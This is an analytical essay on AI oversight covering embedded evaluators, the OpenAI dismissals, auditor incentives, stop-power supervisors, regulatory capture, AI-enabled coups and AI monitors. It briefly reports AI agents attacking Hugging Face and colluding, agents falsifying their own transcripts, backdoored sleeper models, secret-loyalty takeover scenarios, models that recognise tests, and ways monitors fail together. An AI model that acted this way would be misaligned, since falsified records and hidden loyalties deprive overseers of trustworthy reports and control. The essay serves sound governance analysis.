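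The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a lenient auditor, and it faces no penalty for missing it. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, notes that the accord creates no public authority that can inspect companies, impose conditions on them or penalize them for breaking those conditions. Matt Calkins, a software executive he interviewed, compares AI to nuclear power, where governments require plants to have safety procedures rather than just waiting for lawsuits after a meltdown.

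Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. If she is right, an auditor who starts in January will have a harder job than one who started a year earlier, which is one reason to favor an accord that starts quickly.

### METR inside Anthropic

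In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, had begun work. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but an outsider can see the evidence and publish a conclusion.

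The terms are generous by industry standards. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them.

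Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, but in 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses. The partnership gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it doesn't make Accenture dishonest.

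The redaction rules mattered within three weeks. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

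Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with less access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two reports covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that evaluators with closer access learn more secrets that they can't repeat. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

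### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also relies on employees who are willing to talk. In late September, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, the company fired all three.

They had been arguing about chain-of-thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It is one of the few ways to see why an agent did something, and investigators used it to study the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni and others at OpenAI wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source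 of the leak.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which OpenAI's research leaders said they had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The statement does not identify the information involved.

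The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He says that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

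Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what either side has published. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal, which Korbak calls normal security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says using Signal was against its rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals. The lost messages could have supported either account, so their absence makes the dispute harder to resolve.

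The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He wants clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors, which would also protect a company from real leaks. METR has asked developers to let it interview staff in private.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within agreed limits.

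The new terms are better than those of a summer trial in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the new terms, Apollo Research and Transluce can tell the public how redactions affect their conclusions.

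Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. The evidence supports him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. So if Transluce found a fault in an unreleased research model like the one in the July incident, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

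Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned the offer down.

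### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

People have argued for decades about whether auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required plants in polluting industries to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

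1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, often at the same chimney.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

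Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few bad firms, caused the dishonesty. The experiment is weaker evidence about which change mattered most, because the plants got the first three together.

The central pool would be the easiest of these changes to copy for AI. A levy on developers could pay evaluators without any one developer controlling the money. METR and Transluce avoid that control by refusing payment, but they still depend on developers for access. An AI developer can usually keep evaluators out if it disliked last year's report, whereas a plant in Gujarat couldn't, because the law required the audit.

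Repeat checks would also work for AI, and in one respect they would be easier. A saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second team could run the same test on it months later, whereas a chimney may emit less on the day the engineers return. Deciding what counts as a pass would be harder, because Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and no comparable number exists for deception. Two honest teams could also get different results because one was better at drawing out a model's abilities.

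Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, and if only a handful of groups can do the work, choosing among them at random changes little. Those groups are also small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with decades of practice. A levy could pay to train more evaluators, but AI companies would compete to hire them.

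The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, even by closing them. Better reports reduced pollution partly because they could lead to these penalties.

### Turning evaluators into supervisors

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outside evaluators this kind of power. They think evaluators with employee-level access are a good start but lack three things that make bank supervision work: funding the company doesn't control, a series of increasingly serious warnings, and the power to act when warnings reach the highest level.

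Under their proposal, all participating developers would pay into a fund run by an independent body, which would pay for a team inside each company. If the team had a concern, it would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person on the team, whom the company could not dismiss, could stop three kinds of action:

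- starting a training run above a stated amount of compute
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox

The arrangement would begin as a contract, because a law would take too long. American bank supervision began similarly. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread and could expel them. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for steps that a developer can take alone. The developer would record its important decisions, name who holds each power, and publish how long each new generation of models took to build and to check, and what must be finished before the next step begins. This would cost some money and invite scrutiny, but it wouldn't require the developer to slow down or reveal what its models can do.

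A contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a developer facing a stop that could waste a year's work might withdraw from the agreement or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that investors, insurers and cloud companies refuse to deal with developers that leave. But Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and own stakes in it, so they would lose money by cutting it off. The proposal also doesn't cover open-weight models once they are public, because there is no longer a single company in which to place a supervisor.

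A developer that was the only one to accept a stop power would fall behind its rivals, so the power would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed. This condition is sensible, but it lets a few reluctant companies delay the power for everyone else.

A supervisor would also make mistakes. Suppose 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and the supervisor's tests catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The supervisor would stop 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about 84% of the stops would be mistakes. Stopping the 18 might easily be worth delaying the safe ones, but a company that had lost money on several false alarms would press hard to weaken the rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their contract would need standards of evidence, time limits on each stop and a fast right of appeal. They leave these for later, although a developer would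 want to see them before signing.

Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and fail to use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor who depended on a company for information, and perhaps for a future job, might hesitate too. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act, and making supervisors wait before joining a company they have supervised.

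Their evidence that the plan would work is thin. They collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, and found that almost all began as a single rule. But they chose the examples themselves, and the list can't show how many similar rules failed and disappeared. They describe the mechanisms as "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

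The proposal also assumes that the supervisor learns of a problem in time. If OpenAI had been under such a supervisor in June 2026, the power to keep agents inside a sandbox would have helped only if the supervisor had understood an alert that OpenAI's own staff misjudged.

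## Who controls the controllers?

A supervisor who can halt an AI company's work could abuse that power or fail to use it, so the supervisor needs supervising too. Whoever does that job will need a supervisor in turn, so adding layers of control seems to move the problem up a level without ever solving it.

This objection is much older than AI. Around the year 100, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture of the economist Hurwicz (2007), contrasts Juvenal with the more trusting Plato. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five hundred years before Juvenal, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

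### Where the chain can stop

Hurwicz agreed with Juvenal that nobody has an infinite supply of guards. But he observed that people enforce many rules fairly well, so the chain of guards watching other guards must be able to stop somewhere. He described several ways it can.

One answer is to bend the chain into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, and each is watched. Hurwicz added the condition that being watched must make a guard honest. The circle fails if the guards agree to split the treasure. He described an agency whose members took bribes and gave their supervisors a share. The supervisors passed a share to their own supervisors, so nobody in the chain had a reason to object.

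The chain of controllers can also end in a person with a reason to act well. Hurwicz used the word "intervenors" for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thought such people were rare but included some judges. This answer works only if a society can recognise them and put them in the right jobs.

Self-interest can also motivate officials to act against corruption. Senior judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation that caught the corrupt agency, and it helped their careers. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corruption, which gives the next one a reason to act against it. This requires free elections and voters who find out what happened and care enough to act on it.

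Some controls work without a guard. Hurwicz's example was a parking lot with a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. The time limits that ended many of the agents' runs during the attack on Hugging Face worked similarly. But somebody has to install these controls, and whoever owns them can usually remove them.

Hurwicz didn't claim that this always works. In his terms, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, which depends partly on what other people do. If everyone else is cheating, a normally law-abiding person may lose by staying honest. So Juvenal's question doesn't prove that control is impossible, but anyone who proposes a new AI supervisor should be able to say where the chain of supervisors above it ends.

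### Three overseers and one paymaster

Suppose three overseers examine every dangerous AI model before its release, and each misses the danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose the same paymaster funds all three, and in 10% of cases fear of losing the money stops all of them from seeing or reporting the danger. If each still misses 20% of dangers overall, each must miss about 11% in the remaining cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss a danger is then:

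0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

All the overseers now miss about 10% of dangers at the same time, more than twelve times as many as before, although each overseer's individual record looks exactly the same. Making overseers independent helps more than hiring more of them. A hundred with the same paymaster would still all miss 10% of dangers, while two independent ones would both miss only 4%.

Overseers can fail together because the same organization pays them, but also because they all rely on the same company's records, trained at the same laboratory or hope to work for the same employer.

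The number of overseers who must object to stop a model also matters. Suppose three independent overseers each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that every station has to report in turn before a rocket launch, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. This makes sense when an explosion is far worse than a delay. In the AI example, the same rule would stop more than a quarter of the safe models.

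### Regulatory capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new company to start a major US airline since the board was created in 1938.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar and gives three companies $100 million each. The companies will hire lawyers to defend the rule, but hardly anyone will fight it to save a dollar. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

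*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how regulatory capture might happen in American AI policy. The experts most often named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. They worried mainly that capture would leave the country with weak rules or none. The interviews record expert opinion from before most of today's AI laws existed, so they are more useful as a list of things to look for than as proof that capture had happened.

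Later events only partly fit the list. Under the White House accord, the companies will agree on their own auditing standards, the sort of influence the experts feared. But in June 2026 the administration restricted the newest models of two leading companies, which officials captured by the industry would have been very unlikely to do.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of industry capture in 2,664 written comments that American agencies had invited on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. A company could use such comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that only its own experts understand. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support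 for the idea that comments *alone* let industry capture regulators.

The word "alone" matters because a company that can phone a senior official has less need to cite evidence in its written comments. Tran and colleagues also measured what commenters submitted, not what agencies did with it. They mention earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study they cite, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

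Companies can also influence evidence before it reaches an official, by funding researchers or controlling the data and computing power that researchers need. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that an industry facing regulation gains from confusing the evidence and then asking for more before anyone acts. The warning is fair, but a request for evidence can also be sincere, and a regulator who ignored it would make more mistakes.

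Money is also going into elections. AI-focused super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July 2026, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by WYSU (2026). One of them, Leading the Future, is backed by technology executives and investors who want lighter regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it had $31.5 million at the end of June. Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three rival super PACs, advocates for AI safety and received $20 million from Anthropic.

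Spending shows that companies are trying to influence policy, not that they have succeeded. It is also hard to tell what capture would look like, because companies want different things. One might gain from having no rules and another from strict ones. So whether a company supports or opposes a law doesn't show whether the law is good.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that groups other than AI companies might also sway the regulator. For example, a profession that expected to lose work to AI might press it to block a safe and useful product. But without a regulator, the companies themselves decide whether to release a product, and they have a larger stake in that decision than any official.

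### Governments that promote what they check

A government can have its own reasons to regulate an industry leniently. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said the two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a separate agency.

AI policy has a similar conflict. Several bills would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models, but promoting American business is a large part of the department's job. It also decides which AI chips companies may export. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he said the United States would receive 25% of the sales. The government therefore stood to earn money from exports that its officials could refuse on security grounds.

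The American AI Security Act would avoid this conflict but create another by assigning the tests to the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking because it breaks into foreign computers. The agency might want to keep a model's most useful attack methods for itself instead of warning the companies whose software they threaten. It reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Outsiders obtained and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the WannaCry attack used it in 2017, disrupting British hospitals.

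Congress could separate these jobs, as it did for nuclear power. An independent agency could test models and decide whether to block them, while the Commerce Department promoted exports and the NSA gave technical advice. Officials would no longer have to act against their own department's goals to do their job well, though industry could still capture the agency.

### When those in charge misuse AI

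Officials can also use AI against the people they are supposed to protect, and they don't need a frontier model. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares systems under different political regimes and finds that the features enabling authoritarian use do not correspond neatly to the type of regime. These features include pooling large amounts of personal data, relying too heavily on automation, and gaps in oversight.

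The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with help from a risk-scoring program that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. Voters were a weaker check. In March, they again made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest in parliament, and he stayed in office. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, so an official can stay in office after a serious abuse if people like the party's other policies.

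In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, and civil servants have to carry them out. In August 1991, officers in an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, which collapsed within days. If machines could do this work, a leader would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse. Davidson and his colleagues identify three ways this could happen:

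- *Open loyalty.* A head of state or company chief replaces staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey only that person.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone trains AI systems to appear to serve the public while working for a hidden master. If those systems help to build the next generation, they can pass the loyalty on.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into a country's military systems.

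There is some evidence for the second possibility. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that a hidden behaviour can survive training, but not that a secret loyalty could survive several generations of models and help anyone take over an army.

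One objection is that the argument requires AI far better than today's, with systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as military strategy and hacking. Software also cannot patrol a street, and no army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines. Davidson and his colleagues reply that a plotter might not need a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not or did not intervene.

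*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated power does not by itself mean that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, rivals and other means of correction fail. Davidson and his colleagues explain this by arguing that AI could replace the people who would otherwise refuse, but they don't show how likely this is.

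A third objection is that the plotters would have to control their own AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI wanted them to, and a would-be dictator could not rely on agents like those. This makes a coup less likely while control is poor. But an AI system that always obeys its owner is more useful to an owner with bad intentions, so better technical control could make a coup easier, and it makes deciding whom AI obeys more important.

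Some readers worry that fear of a human coup could draw attention away from the danger of AI itself taking over. In practice, some of the same safeguards can help against both. An audit for hidden goals could find either a model's secret loyalty to its maker or an aim that nobody intended, and strong security makes it harder for anyone to tamper with the model.

### Remedies and what they rely on

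An old remedy is to divide power among several institutions that check one another, as in Hurwicz's circle. James Madison, defending the US Constitution in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He expected presidents, legislators and judges to restrain one another by guarding their own powers. This works less well when one party controls several branches and its members would rather protect their leader than their institution.

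Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that very capable AI could weaken divided powers in another way. He imagines an AI that is far more capable than people and has authority over part of government. A court, a legislature and an auditor would all depend on people being able to judge what it was doing. If nobody could, these seemingly separate checks would fail together, as the three overseers with one paymaster did. The case is hypothetical, but a milder form of the problem already exists. If a court, a Senate committee and an auditor all rely on one developer's logs, a gap in those logs affects all three.

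Courts can stop an official who exceeds the law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later, and he returned them. That was quick for a court, but it would be slow compared with an AI system that could copy itself in minutes. The ruling also worked only because Truman accepted that he had lost and obeyed it.

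Legislatures can limit officials' powers in advance, for example by making emergency powers expire. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that such powers tend to become normal and to grow. An expiry date helps only if someone other than the official using the powers has to approve the renewal. Under a 1976 American law, national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Presidents have kept renewing Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote. A better rule for AI would end an emergency order after, say, 60 days unless Congress approved an extension.

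*Published reasons* make a bad decision easier to challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies record each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names. An agency could keep the same kind of record when it blocked a model or allowed a risky one. Some details would have to stay secret, but the agency could still disclose that it had made a decision.

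They would have reviewers judge the decision as well as its outcome, because otherwise people in charge learn to avoid difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They also admit that a record achieves little if the person named in it cannot be penalized.

Records can be false or incomplete, so outsiders also depend on *whistleblowers*. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or particular people inside the company, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not list outside evaluators among the people they may tell. It might therefore not have protected someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR, even if his account is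 right.

Whistleblower laws also work only if people can see what is happening. Davidson and his colleagues point out that AI systems could develop weapons without any human staff who might report it. Requiring a minimum number of people to work on the most dangerous projects would make companies somewhat less efficient, but it would preserve the chance that someone on the project objects.

### When the control becomes the danger

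A critic can accept all these remedies and still object that strong controls create the power they are meant to check. To stop everyone from training a dangerous model, an authority would have to know where the world's AI chips were and be able to shut them down. Whoever captured that authority could shut down their rivals' chips and keep the technology for themselves.

Davidson and his colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2030. The American government puts frontier AI development under one authority for national security. The man in charge replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, builds secret loyalties into the systems the military uses, and takes over. In the story, centralising development gave him the opportunity. Fear of such a coup could also encourage one, because a president who took the threat seriously might install loyal supporters in the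 AI companies before a rival did.

An authority could be dangerous even if it never did anything wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone has an unchecked ability to interfere with them, however kindly that person behaves. On this view, there must be a way to overrule the director of an AI regulator, even if the first director has good intentions.

The power to stop something is less dangerous than the power to use it. A health inspector can close a restaurant but cannot take over the kitchen. An AI regulator that could block a training run, but could not run the model, copy it or hand it to another part of the government, would have much less that was worth stealing. It could still favour one company by blocking the others, so it would need published criteria and a quick appeals process. The same distinction also counts against having the government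 develop frontier AI and police its own work.

Power would still be concentrated without the authority, because the heads of a few companies already decide which models to train and who may use them. Spreading powerful models widely would weaken those companies but make misuse harder to monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that the result depends on who can contest and correct decisions. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep a regulator's powers narrow, but not to leave the companies unchecked.

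### AI systems as overseers

People already need help to oversee AI because there is too much to read. A person who spent one minute on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic scanned. An AI reviewer can also work at any hour and respond within seconds, which matters if an agent is in the middle of an attack.

But an AI overseer can make mistakes or pursue the wrong goal, so it needs oversight too. The simplest answer, a second AI system that watches the first, works well only if the two fail in different ways, and two copies of the same model rarely do. The copies might even cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

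Buying AI overseers from different companies only partly protects against shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that guessed at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study used ordinary questions, not attempts to hide an attack, but it gives a reason to doubt that several AI overseers are independent.

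In his comparison of existing ways to govern AI, Rost describes a related problem with disclosure. It works when a company is hiding something that people could understand, but much less well when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, or when AI is part of the oversight process. Some of the agents in July put false entries in their own transcripts, and an AI reviewer that trusted those transcripts would have passed the false information on to the people relying on its review.

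People can use a weaker model, which they have more reason to trust, to monitor a stronger one. Researchers at Redwood Research tested this in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 look for deliberate flaws in code written by the more capable GPT-4, and sending the most suspicious code to people. A weaker model is less able to carry out a secret plan of its own, but it also understands less of what it reads. As the gap between the two models grows, the weaker one will miss more.

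Simple software, such as a time limit on every run or a proven limit on payments, can back up the AI overseers. It has no goals, cannot be persuaded, and does not share the mistakes that two language models may both have learned.

People can also test whether their AI overseers make mistakes independently. A company or regulator could plant 1,000 known faults in the material that three overseers review. If each misses 200 and their mistakes are independent, about 8 faults should get past all three. If 100 do, the overseers share a weakness. An outside body should choose the faults and keep them secret, so that nobody can train the overseers to find those specific faults. But the test can include only faults that people have thought of, so the overseers might still share a weakness that nobody knows to look for.
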